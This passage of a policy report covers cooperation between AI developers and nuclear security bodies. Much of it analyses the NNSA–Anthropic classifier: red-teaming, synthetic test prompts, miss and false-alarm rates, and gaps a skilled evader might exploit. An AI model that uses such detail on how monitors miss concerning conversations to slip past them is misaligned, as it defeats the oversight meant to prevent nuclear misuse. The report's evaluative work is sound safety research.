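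It is unclear how far this binds private people. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case once similar material had appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the question. AI models make the question more pressing because they combine scattered public facts for anyone who asks. A company tester who gets a correct answer about weapons may be holding Restricted Data without knowing it. Asking the government may not help. Officials have a policy of not commenting on whether such material is accurate, because confirming it would also reveal information.

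National rules also restrict information about security at nuclear facilities. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits access to details of guards, alarms and response plans, which it calls "Safeguards Information", a third meaning of "safeguards". Regulators also give operators a description of the attackers they must be able to defeat, known as the design basis threat, and keep its details secret. An outsider who doesn't know what a plant can already withstand cannot tell whether help from an AI model would make a difference to an attacker.

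The IAEA's secrets are different because most of the information it holds belongs to others. Under the standard safeguards agreement, it must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. It may not pass what it learns to any other State, organisation or person, except for specific information given to its own Board and to staff who need it. It can publish summaries about nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the States concerned agree. Inspectors remain bound by confidentiality after they leave. A former inspector at a workshop can therefore explain how inspections work but not what they found in a particular country. Nobody at the IAEA can waive this rule for a cooperative company.

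These rules make it very hard for an AI company to set a nuclear threshold in its safety framework. The company has to pick an ability that would bring a real attacker noticeably closer to success, which requires knowing what is already public, what the attacker still lacks, and which missing piece is hardest to get. It can research what is public, but much of the rest is secret.

Designing a test is harder still, because somebody has to mark the answers. A physicist without clearance can be alarmed by a confident but wrong answer about weapons, or see no harm in a dull paragraph that contains one correct remark. The people who could tell the difference usually can't mark the answers at the company's office, because their marks would reveal which answers were right.

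### Working around the secrets

One remedy is for the company to employ people with security clearances. A government agency has to sponsor each person for specific work, and in the United States that person normally has to be a citizen. The company also needs an approved place to discuss and store classified information. A retired weapons scientist who joins an AI company must still keep old secrets but loses access to new ones. Even an employee with a current clearance can't tell uncleared colleagues why a result is dangerous. Cleared staff are therefore most useful for reading an agency's findings and turning them into instructions that the engineers may see, such as a request to test one subject again.

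A government agency can also act as intermediary. It tests the model on its own premises, as the NNSA has done with Anthropic's, and tells the company only what the company is allowed to know. This arrangement is the easiest to defend legally because the secrets stay within the agency. But the company has to take much of the verdict on trust and wait until the agency has time. An agency also knows mainly its own country's secrets and will work only with companies its government trusts. Most countries have no agency with weapons knowledge, so a developer based in one of them would have to ask a foreign government to test its model.

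The third remedy is to work on unclassified proxies, which are harmless tasks that need the same ability as the dangerous task. Trainers in nuclear security already use invented facilities for their exercises. A company could give a model a stack of made-up licence documents for such a facility and measure how much unstated information the model infers from them. This would test the ability to draw conclusions from masses of scattered information, which was the ability that most worried the experts in the Vienna workshops. Somebody who knows real facilities would still have to judge whether the invented one is realistic enough, but an official can do that with much less risk than providing the correct answers about a real plant.

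The best-known result of these routes is the classifier that the NNSA and Anthropic built. No public equivalent exists for facility security. A company starting there would probably do best to use proxies first, because it can do so without waiting for a clearance.

### What the companies keep back

AI companies have secrets of their own. Competitors would like to know the abilities of unreleased models and the results of internal tests, and people trying to get round a model's safeguards would like to know how those safeguards work. A company also has legal and commercial reasons not to admit that its product could help a saboteur, because regulators, journalists and lawyers could quote the admission.

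Barry (2026), in *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit*, describes an April 2026 interview of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel spent about forty minutes asking, in six different ways, what responsibility a chip seller bears if an adversary uses its chips to train a model that is dangerously good at cyber-attacks. In Barry's account, Huang never quite answered. Barry is a critic and Nvidia is mainly a chip company, but a nuclear regulator who questions an AI executive in public should expect similar caution.

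Going through an industry body, as the Vienna series did with the FMF, probably makes it easier for firms to talk, because no single firm has to present its own weaknesses in front of its rivals. But the nuclear experts may hear only a joint view and not learn which company does what. A plant regulator who needs to know about a particular model before its release would do better to sign a mutual non-disclosure agreement directly with the developer.

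Nuclear specialists stay away partly because they already have other problems to deal with. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who used to run arms control and nonproliferation policy at the US National Security Council, recalled that people working on nuclear weapons usually asked why they should take up AI when they already had problems such as delayed modernisation programmes. He was talking about weapons policy, but the IAEA's inspectors and security staff are also short of time and money. AI companies' safety frameworks now give nuclear risk little weight, so an employee who wants to spend a week in Vienna may struggle to justify it. An organiser has to offer each side help with a problem it already has, which might be a backlog of camera footage for inspectors or a classifier that keeps flagging physics students for a company.

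### Fast products and slow agreements

The IAEA's Board took about six years after the Gulf War to approve the model Additional Protocol, and nearly three decades later 47 States with safeguards agreements still had no Protocol in force. IAEA guidance on nuclear security also usually takes years to produce, even though it is not binding. A committee of experts from member States reviews each draft, and all members then have 120 days to comment.

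AI companies release new models every few months and revise their policies almost as readily. If the IAEA had started writing guidance in spring 2025 based on Anthropic's new threshold for help to State weapons programmes, the company might well have dropped the threshold before the guidance came out. Commercial motives push private firms to move faster than public institutions can follow, according to Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay.

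The slowness is partly justified. States accept intrusive inspections partly because they had a say in the rules, and operators can't rebuild fences or retrain guards every quarter. Diplomats are also unlikely to move faster at a company's request.

One option is to keep fast-changing facts out of documents that are slow to revise. Formal guidance could tell operators to plan for an attacker who has the best available model, without naming any model or score. An informal group could then meet often enough to keep regulators up to date on what that model can do. Lackner and Kara's proposal is compatible with this, since they reject a "static, checklist approach" and want continuing conversation. Nobody has yet shown that this arrangement works. The first two Vienna meetings were three months apart, which is close to the interval between model releases, but two meetings are too few to judge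 by.

### The same words for different things

"Safeguards" is the best-known source of confusion, but other terms cause it too, including "nuclear security." The IAEA uses that term for protection against theft and sabotage, while NTI (2025) plans an expert study group on "emerging technologies and nuclear security" that aims to help prevent nuclear war. An AI company invited to discuss AI and nuclear security can't tell from the title whether the subject is the physical protection of reactors or the risk of nuclear war, and may send the wrong person.

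"Verification" is also ambiguous. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) distinguishes the IAEA's work from arms control. The IAEA checks inside a State that a civil nuclear programme is really civil, whereas in arms control States check on each other, for example to confirm that neither has more weapons than a treaty allows. Panda finds that AI writers who borrow from nuclear history often conflate the two. To a software engineer, "verification" may instead mean a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's risk tiers, but reactor operators use it to describe a reactor that is running normally.

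Speakers at a December 2025 panel in Vienna stressed the need for a common lexicon, according to VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2025). The VCDNP does not report that anyone agreed to write one.

A list of agreed terms may not be enough either. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" over military AI, warning that without one, Washington and Beijing could use the same words to justify very different amounts of machine autonomy. A company and a nuclear agency could likewise both promise to block "sensitive nuclear information" and mean different things by it. Each entry in a lexicon should come with a few examples of what it covers and what it doesn't. Two people can write a page of these in an afternoon and send it out with the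 invitation.

### A few countries and 181 members

The leading AI developers are in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, while the IAEA answers to 181 member States. If American companies and an American agency decide which nuclear questions a popular model will answer, an engineer in Ghana or Brazil has to live with a decision their government had no say in. Many governments already care about such limits because Article IV of the NPT promises them access to peaceful nuclear knowledge. The FMF doesn't solve the problem, since its four founders are all American.

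In one attempt to bridge the main divide, experts from the United States and China met at the VCDNP's offices in Vienna on 5 December 2025. It was a track 2 meeting, which is one between private experts who cannot commit their governments. (In track 1.5 meetings, officials also take part, usually in a personal capacity.) The Geneva Centre for Security Policy organised it with the VCDNP and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and scheduled it for the day after an IAEA symposium on AI and nuclear energy.

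The chair's summary, GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), makes only a few general observations. The experts expected both countries to seek dominance but thought they should not do so at the expense of safety, security and nonproliferation standards. They said scientific diplomacy between the two had worked in the past but that mutual suspicion and economic competition now limited it. The one opening they saw was to use AI to help other countries run nuclear power plants more safely and securely.

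The GCSP does not name the participants or report any agreed outcome or plan for another meeting. Nuclear energy was still a sensible subject. Both countries want to export it, so their experts can discuss it without accusing each other, and security and nonproliferation come up naturally because buyers need both. But a meeting of two countries leaves out the other 179 IAEA members, including those that would buy the plants.

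The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an older dialogue, on military AI, since 2019. The Straits Times reports that the dialogue's latest proposals, such as a hotline for AI incidents, have no official endorsement. Still, it has lasted through two changes of US president and much tension between the two governments, which suggests that private experts can keep talking when officials can't.

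For the remaining countries, the cheapest option is to hold meetings beside IAEA events, when their delegates are already in Vienna. Organisers could reserve some seats for regulators from countries that have nuclear facilities but no major AI developer. These regulators would be the first to notice if an AI model's safeguard blocked ordinary work.

### Training people who know both fields

Lackner and Kara write that few people are expert in both nuclear security and frontier AI models. The researcher Sam Winter-Levy made a similar point about nuclear deterrence on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that AI experts understand the technology but not nuclear weapons, while the nuclear community doesn't entirely keep up with AI.

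The largest documented effort to change this is the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator, which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, launched in February 2026. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded it with a $400,000 grant (IST, 2026). Participants have typically spent seven to ten years or more in nuclear policy and related fields. They keep their jobs, and from March to December they attend monthly online seminars, work on policy projects in small groups and spend five days in the San Francisco Bay Area with people who build AI systems.

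IST accepted 26 people of six nationalities from more than 100 applicants, according to its *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). If the grant covers only this group, the cost is about $15,000 per person, which is modest for training senior staff.

The programme mainly covers AI in nuclear weapons systems, such as early warning and decision support, and its stated purpose is to reduce the risk of escalation and improve crisis management. Nonproliferation is a different subject, and learning how AI might cause errors in an early-warning system doesn't teach a person how a model might help a smuggler. IST also gave preference to applicants from the United States, its allies and partner countries. Judging by their listed employers, 20 of the 26 participants work for the US government, its armed forces, its weapons laboratories and plants, or a research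 institute that serves it. The rest come from NATO, the UN, a university, a foundation and two non-governmental organisations.

Some members work on nonproliferation. IST mentions people who reduce stocks of weapons-usable material, develop monitoring technology at the NNSA, or help set ethical rules for the use of AI in IAEA safeguards. A company looking for its first contact on the nuclear side could reasonably start with them.

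The Bay Area week took place in July. Mishra (2026), in *On the Ground in Silicon Valley*, places it at the intersection of AI and "nuclear security", using the term more broadly than the IAEA does. In September Catherine Murphy, a second member of IST's staff, wrote about the same week in *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy, 2026), stressing an urgent need for shared literacy between AI innovators and nuclear policymakers. That need is believable, but it was also the reason for starting the programme, so it is weak evidence that the week worked. Murphy also leads the accelerator, according to her IST staff profile, *Catherine Murphy*, so she is not a neutral judge. Better evidence would be a participant who changed a policy or procedure after going home, but it is too early to expect much of that.

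The training also goes in only one direction. Nuclear specialists learn about AI, but none of the 26 is listed as working for an AI company, and the programme doesn't send AI engineers to learn about nuclear facilities. Jones suggests inviting AI company staff to nuclear policy workshops, whether or not the workshops are about AI. An engineer who attends a two-day workshop on transporting nuclear material will learn what specialists worry about when the discussion isn't tailored to a technology company.

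### A standing channel in Vienna

Training people takes years, so Lackner and Kara's first recommendation is for existing experts to talk regularly. They propose scheduled, informal, non-attributable meetings hosted by civil society organisations. Regulators could ask what current models can do, and developers could ask what matters at a nuclear facility. Over time, the same people would form a core group that understands both fields. The meetings would also cover how AI could improve security, which gives the nuclear participants a reason to attend besides hearing about new threats.

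Such meetings are much easier to arrange when they are informal. Officials who speak for a government need instructions from their capital, and a formal meeting usually ends with an argument over the text of a statement. Under the Chatham House Rule, which the VCDNP used in December 2025, participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who was there.

Lackner and Kara hope that both sides could share sensitive information under the Chatham House Rule. The Rule protects speakers from being quoted by name, but it gives no protection under secrecy law. An official who discloses Restricted Data, a plant's alarm layout or an IAEA inspection finding commits the same offence or breach of duty in an informal meeting as anywhere else. Participants can still share sensitive matters such as a frank opinion of a company's tests, or an unpublished result that the company has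 agreed to release. Organisers should explain this beforehand, particularly to AI staff who have never worked with classified information and may press for details.

The VCDNP and the FMF tested the idea on 2 December 2025 with a half-day meeting followed by a panel discussion. The panelists were Zaheed Kara of the FMF, Ross King of the Austrian Institute of Technology, Kitty Lai from the INTERPOL unit that works against radiological and nuclear terrorism, and Rodney Busquim e Silva from the IAEA's Division of Nuclear Security. The group was well suited to discussing theft and sabotage because the IAEA sent a member of its security staff rather than a safeguards inspector, and INTERPOL works with the police forces that would have to deal with an actual suspect.

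According to the VCDNP, the speakers agreed that nuclear security remains each State's responsibility but that States must cooperate. They pointed out that an attack on a nuclear facility would also damage public support for nuclear energy everywhere, which gives operators a shared interest in one another's security. They also wanted to be able to trace an AI system's steps back when something goes wrong, and one suggestion was for States to fund the enforcement of rules on this. The request reflects nuclear practice, in which investigators of a reactor incident expect to find a cause. AI developers can record what a model did, but they can't yet fully explain why a large model produced a given answer. A nuclear regulator who doesn't know this could write rules that no developer can meet, and could learn it in an hour's meeting with developers.

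What happened afterwards is less clear. The VCDNP lists the themes of the discussion but no decisions, assignments or date for a next meeting.

### Who pays and who sets the agenda

The FMF's funding of the Vienna workshops could have influenced the choice of topics as well as the conclusions. The workshops were closed, so outsiders can't check which topics came up and were then dropped. Leaving out the AI products that nuclear plants use kept the project focused, but it also let companies that sell to plants avoid an awkward subject.

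Kara's job adds to the concern. Lackner and Kara call their report independent research, and its biographical note describes Kara as an AI safety researcher with experience in the AI industry. But Kara spoke as the FMF's AI Safety Manager at the panel that presented the report, so one of the two authors worked for the funder when the report came out. Lackner's years at the IAEA are some reassurance, but the finding that the burden falls mostly on the nuclear side deserves more scrutiny than it would in a report by two outsiders.

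There are good replies to this objection. The report discloses the funding on its first pages. Its main argument is that facilities must be secure against an attacker with an unrestricted open-weight model, and readers can follow that reasoning without trusting anybody. Lackner and Kara also give the developers tasks. Given how stretched the IAEA's budget is, the 2025 meeting might not have happened without industry money.

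Barry argues for doing this kind of work in public, through a formal mechanism for dialogue between industry and government. In 1976 Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, chaired a task force for the Pentagon and explained on the record what his industry's products could do in an adversary's hands. Congress put much of his 39-page report into the Export Administration Act of 1979. Barry contrasts this with a case from 1982 to 1984, in which a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union eight milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Some congressional estimates of the cost to the US Navy ran as high as $30 billion.

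Bucy also had a commercial interest in the rules he was helping to write, so his case is closer to Vienna than it seems. Unlike in Vienna, though, anyone who thought he was favouring his industry could read the report and say so before Congress acted. Public discussion of how to attack nuclear facilities would be unwise, but much of the subject is harmless. For example, the US National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design* is a public webinar on how AI could help make new reactors harder to misuse.

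A reasonable compromise is to keep the discussion closed but publish nearly everything else about the meeting, including the funders, the organisations present, the topics covered and left out, and the conclusions. Someone from the nuclear side should also have an equal say in the agenda. Jones reports that AI experts trust non-governmental and international organisations more than private companies, so a neutral host would probably help with both groups.

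Mixed funding would be better still. NTI wants the US Congress to set up a national commission on innovation in nuclear security and to create new ways of working with commercial innovators. This would bring in public money, but only from one country. Foundations are another source, as the accelerator shows, but they have their own small circles of contacts. James McKeon, who welcomed the accelerator on behalf of the Carnegie Corporation, appears to be the James McKeon who wrote the September essay with Panda. That essay proposes an "expert verification exchange" between the nuclear and AI fields. This overlap isn't improper, but it means that the same few people turn up as funders, authors and organisers, and that an outsider with a different view may never be invited.

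### How to tell whether a channel works

Anyone deciding whether to join a channel, or to keep funding one, can start by checking whether the listed participants can change anything. A company's policy staff can explain its position, but the person who designs its tests can alter them the following week. The nuclear equivalent of that test designer is a regulator who writes security requirements or an official who can authorise the release of information.

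| Channel | Who took part | Known result | Does it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCDNP and FMF meetings, 2025 | AI developers and nuclear security experts; IAEA and INTERPOL staff on the December panel | A public report with recommendations | Lackner and Kara propose regular meetings |
| US–China expert meeting, December 2025 | Private experts from the two countries | A short chair's summary | GCSP reports one meeting |
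| IST accelerator, 2026 | 26 practitioners, mostly from the US government and its laboratories | Too early to tell | IST is recruiting for 2027 |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | US and Chinese security experts | Proposals on military AI, without official endorsement | Yes, since 2019 |

Changes made after a meeting are better evidence of its value than praise for it. In its annual report for 2025, IST quotes an unnamed leader at a frontier AI company who said that an exercise that July "had a profound influence on the direction of our research". This is encouraging, but IST organised the exercise and chose the quotation, which doesn't show what the company did differently. There is a similar gap in the evidence from an earlier IST workshop on AI in nuclear command systems. IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) presents getting the three groups into one room as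 a success, but that is only a first step.

An outsider could check for evidence such as a revised test, a new line in a company's safety framework, a change in a regulator's guidance or a named contact for urgent questions. If the details are secret, the company can still state that it changed a test after expert advice, and the agency can confirm that it gave the advice. If a channel's members have met for a year and nobody can name one such change, they should probably spend their time elsewhere.

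Channels also tend to depend on one or two people. The IAEA normally limits its professional staff to about seven years of service, diplomats move every three or four, and people at AI companies change jobs often. When a contact leaves, the replacement may never have heard of the arrangement. IST's *Call for Applications* (2026) invites candidates for a 2027 cohort until 8 January, which is a good sign for the accelerator because a second group can learn from the first. People running a smaller channel can protect it by having two contacts in each organisation, keeping a short written record of what they have agreed, and holding a handover meeting whenever a contact leaves.

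## Building and testing a safeguard against nuclear misuse of a model

The NNSA and Anthropic took about sixteen months to produce their nuclear classifier, from the first tests in April 2024 to the announcement in August 2025. For most of that time, NNSA staff were red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models, and neither organization was building the classifier.

### From secret tests to a list the company could read

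The NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet and was due to test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet next, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in one. The company prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business.

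NNSA staff could draw on classified knowledge when they asked questions and judged the answers, but Anthropic's ordinary staff couldn't watch them do it. The company told Axios that it would share findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests, but it didn't make the findings public. Outsiders therefore don't know whether either model gave an answer that would have helped a weapons programme. The decision to build a classifier doesn't show that one did, because the two partners may have wanted it simply as a precaution.

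After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a possibly concerning conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says it was crucial that the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's team have it. People can use such a list without knowing the reasons behind it, much as a customs officer can stop a certain type of valve without knowing what it does in an enrichment plant.

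### Testing with invented conversations

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA its secrets, so they could not test the classifier by running it on real conversations and having nuclear experts mark the results.

They used synthetic conversations instead. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched each prompt's correct label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on the agency's comments, and they repeated the cycle.

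Anthropic has described this exchange only in outline, so parts of the last column below are inferences from the secrecy rules.

| Step | What the NNSA could share | What Anthropic could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Conclusions that it could release | Classified questions, and the reasons an answer was dangerous |
| Risk indicators | The list itself | The classified knowledge behind each entry |
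| Synthetic tests | Example prompts, and its verdict on the labels | Any classified reasons for a verdict |
| Use on real conversations | Nothing further that Anthropic has reported | Whether the agency would agree with a label on a real conversation |

Anthropic found this exchange harder than the engineering. The method takes few resources to copy and requires neither engineers with security clearances nor access to customers' conversations, so it would suit other subjects where an agency and a company both have information to protect.

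It also has a weakness, because the NNSA's advice shaped both the classifier and the test. A high score shows that the classifier applies the agency's list well, but not that the list is complete or that a conversation matching it is really dangerous. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the last round of testing used new prompts. If the teams corrected the classifier's mistakes on some prompts and then tested it on the same ones, the score would be too high. A developer that repeats the exercise should ask the agency to hold back some prompts until the end, preferably ones written by experts who haven't seen the earlier mistakes.

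### What the percentages mean

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the queries about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all queries correctly. It called the results preliminary.

The remaining 5.2 per cent is the share of concerning conversations that the classifier labelled benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) originally presented it as the share of benign conversations labelled harmful, but was later corrected. Anthropic's own chart confirms the correction, since it shows every benign prompt correctly labelled.

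The 96 per cent figure, which most of the coverage led with, combines both kinds of prompt and so depends on how many of each were in the test. This makes it possible to work out the mix. All the errors were missed concerning prompts. If h is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

0.052 × h = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

and h is about 0.73. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, and only about a quarter were benign.

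The smallest test that fits both percentages and FedScoop's figure of more than 300 prompts would have had about 316 prompts, about 231 of them concerning and 85 benign. The classifier would have missed 12 of the concerning ones. Anthropic hasn't published these counts, and the estimates hold only if all the prompts FedScoop mentions were in the reported test. The test could have been somewhat larger, but it probably had between 80 and 100 benign prompts.

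The test included 231 concerning prompts, enough to place the true detection rate for prompts of that kind between about 91 and 97 per cent, allowing for chance. Real users may be harder to classify. Anthropic acknowledges that the synthetic data gave "clear examples" of harmful and benign exchanges, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising". Anthropic also did not present the figure as a measure of how well the classifier works against a skilled person trying to avoid detection.

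The finding of no false alarms is much less secure, because it depends on only about 85 prompts. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n benign prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true error rate p were about 3.5 per cent, the chance of seeing no errors in 85 prompts would be about 5 per cent. A shortcut called the rule of three gives a similar result. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, and 3 divided by 85 is also about 3.5 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but 85 prompts are too few to show that.

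### A million conversations

Very few people who ask about nuclear matters are trying to build a weapon, so an error rate of 3.5 per cent is a serious problem for this product, though it would be acceptable in many others.

Suppose a company's users have 1,000,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, of which 100 are concerning. (Both numbers are invented.) At the reported detection rate, the classifier flags about 95 of the 100. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent, it also flags about 35,000 of the 999,900 benign conversations. Of the roughly 35,100 flagged conversations, only about one in 370 is concerning.

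The table repeats the calculation for lower false-alarm rates. Its last column shows how many benign prompts the company would have to test, with no false alarms, before it could claim a rate no higher than the one in the first column.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are concerning | Benign prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 35,000 | 1 in 370 | 85 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 | 300 |
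| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About half | 30,000 |

Overall accuracy does not show whether a safeguard can detect misuse. A program that labelled all of the million conversations benign would be right 99.99 per cent of the time but would miss every harmful one.

The example assumes that all the conversations are about nuclear subjects, but Anthropic points out that such conversations are rare. If only 10,000 of the million conversations concern nuclear subjects, and the classifier never flags the others, the same 3.5 per cent rate produces only about 350 false alarms, and more than one flag in five is correct. Anyone who quotes a false-alarm rate should therefore say whether it applies to all conversations or only to those on nuclear subjects.

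Anthropic's test had too few benign prompts for this purpose. A company can write thousands of easy ones about reactor physics or radiotherapy without access to secret information, but testing on 3,000 of these would prove little. The useful prompts look worrying but are harmless, such as questions for a thesis on the history of a weapons programme, an export-control officer's query about centrifuge parts or a novelist's request for help with a plot. An agency like the NNSA would need to confirm that the hardest cases are benign, and its experts have limited time.

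### What happened with real conversations

Anthropic deployed the classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic and described it as an experimental addition to its other model safeguards. It says the classifier monitors conversations but doesn't say whether a flag also interrupts the model's answer. This matters to users because, if it does, a false alarm could keep a student from getting help with homework instead of only taking up a reviewer's time.

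The classifier raised some false alarms when news from the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, flagging conversations that were about the news. Anthropic found the mistake by using a second stage, called hierarchical summarisation, to look at many flagged conversations together. One question about uranium enrichment may look suspicious on its own, but hundreds of similar questions in the week of a crisis probably come from people following the news.

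In the example above, the first stage flags about 35,100 conversations. At five minutes each, one person working full time would need nearly a year and a half to read them. If a second stage correctly clears 99 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5 per cent of the concerning conversations, the reviewer is left with about 350 false alarms and 90 concerning conversations, or roughly a week's work. The second stage would miss about five concerning conversations, in addition to the five that the first stage missed. These second-stage rates are assumptions, because Anthropic hasn't published any, and without them outsiders can't tell how well the whole system works.

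Anthropic offers one episode as evidence that the classifier catches real misuse. During routine tests, some of its red-teamers, who didn't know that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, which the classifier flagged. This evidence is useful because the red-teamers weren't trying to test the classifier. But Anthropic doesn't say how many such prompts there were or whether the classifier missed any, and the red-teamers' prompts may differ from a real proliferator's.

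Anthropic could remove most of the doubt that its small synthetic test left about false alarms by publishing how many conversations the classifier flags per million. If it flags 50 in a million, at most 50 of those can be false alarms. The company must already have this number, and publishing it would reveal no secrets or user data. Separate figures for ordinary weeks and weeks with nuclear news would also help.

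The miss rate is much harder to measure on real traffic. In the example, the classifier misses about five concerning conversations in a million, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 200,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations, on average, to find one. Synthetic tests and red-teaming will probably remain the only practical way to estimate the miss rate, so the estimate will depend heavily on the quality of the test prompts.

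### Whether a model without secrets needs guarding

A sceptic could say that Claude has no nuclear weapons secrets to reveal, because governments don't give them to AI companies to train on. Anthropic's description of its training data supports that premise. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, lists public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, material from paid contractors, conversations that users agreed to share, and data that the company generated itself. A web crawler might pick up a leaked document, but nothing on the list suggests access to classified archives.

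On this view, the classifier guards against a danger that hardly exists and mainly makes the company look responsible. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has made a similar but broader criticism of Anthropic's safety policies in general, not of the classifier specifically. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that these policies have always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on the harm that today's chatbots do, for example through ordinary errors.

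The best reply is that a secret can be assembled from public information. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. According to CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?*, published by a technology-policy centre at Princeton, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. The experts in the Vienna workshops similarly worried that a model could draw sensitive conclusions about nuclear facilities from scattered documents.

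But if Phillips could produce a paper design as a student with a library in 1976, a model that does the same today may add less to that step than people fear. A design is also useless without nuclear material, which Phillips didn't have.

The sceptic is probably right that ordinary leaking is a small risk, but that doesn't mean a model trained on public data is harmless. How harmful it could be depends on how much more it helps someone than patient use of a search engine would. The NNSA may have learned a lot about this during its year of tests, but the public hasn't seen the results. In the meantime, a classifier that only monitors is a precaution with fairly few drawbacks. The case for a classifier that blocks answers is weaker, because it would hinder every nuclear engineer who uses the model.

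### Relying on a list nobody can check

Anthropic also has to trust a list of indicators whose reasons it can't fully examine. If an entry is too broad, the classifier will flag legitimate work, and the company may not know enough to challenge the entry. If an important sign is missing, Anthropic is unlikely to notice. Users are even less able to challenge mistakes, since a researcher whose conversation is flagged may never find out, and the company couldn't fully explain the flag if asked.

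Some of this is unavoidable. A public list would tell proliferators what to avoid, and the NNSA is better qualified to write one than any company. But an agency is also likely to make its list too broad, because officials will be blamed for a missed weapons programme and will rarely hear about a chemist who gave up on a question.

People who are allowed to see the list could check it without publishing it. A second national laboratory, which took no part in writing the indicators, could review them and try them on difficult benign cases. Anthropic could ask the NNSA to reconsider any entry that produces many false alarms, describing the conversations in general terms instead of handing them over. The company could also publish the broad subjects the classifier covers and how many times reviewers overruled it. Outsiders can already test whether Claude refuses ordinary coursework questions,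 but they can't see the flags a monitoring system raises, so they depend on the company for those figures.

### The dispute of 2026

When Anthropic first described the tests in November 2024, Axios noted that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of president two months later. This partnership continued under the Trump administration, during which the classifier came out, but it ran into problems in February 2026 for reasons unrelated to nonproliferation.

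Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, seeking assurances that the military wouldn't use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months. But Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, writes that agencies generally had six months.

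The order directly affected the Department of Energy, the NNSA's parent department. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists the department among Claude's users, with the model available throughout the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In March an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". It is unclear how the review ended or whether work on the classifier continues.

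The order for agencies to stop using Claude affects red-teaming more than the classifier. Anthropic runs the classifier on its own computers and already has the list of indicators, so it can continue without the government. But NNSA staff have to use Claude to red-team it. Without new tests, the list will gradually go out of date. The NNSA worked on models from 2024, and Anthropic has released several generations since. The indicators describe what people ask, so they should go out of date more slowly than a test of what a model knows, but somebody still needs to check them against how people use current models.

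Anthropic's later publications don't resolve the question. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on radiological and nuclear risks. The contents of Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 list evaluations for chemical and biological weapons but no nuclear section. Between the two, the company rewrote its safety policy and dropped the nuclear threshold, which could explain the change. It may still be testing for nuclear risk without reporting it there.

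Some security work with the government continued despite the order. By June, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in government computer systems, and an official told the Associated Press that the model identified some within hours. The Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) also reports that the administration ordered Anthropic that month to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and that the company switched them off for everyone to comply.

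A company and an agency starting a similar project can guard against some of this by keeping the testing agreement separate from any contract to sell AI to the government, so that a dispute over sales doesn't automatically end the testing. The agreement should state that the company may keep using the indicators if the partnership stops, and should set dates for rechecking them. These terms wouldn't bind a president who wanted to end all contact, but they would give officials a reason to treat safety testing as a special case.

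### Whether other developers can use the method

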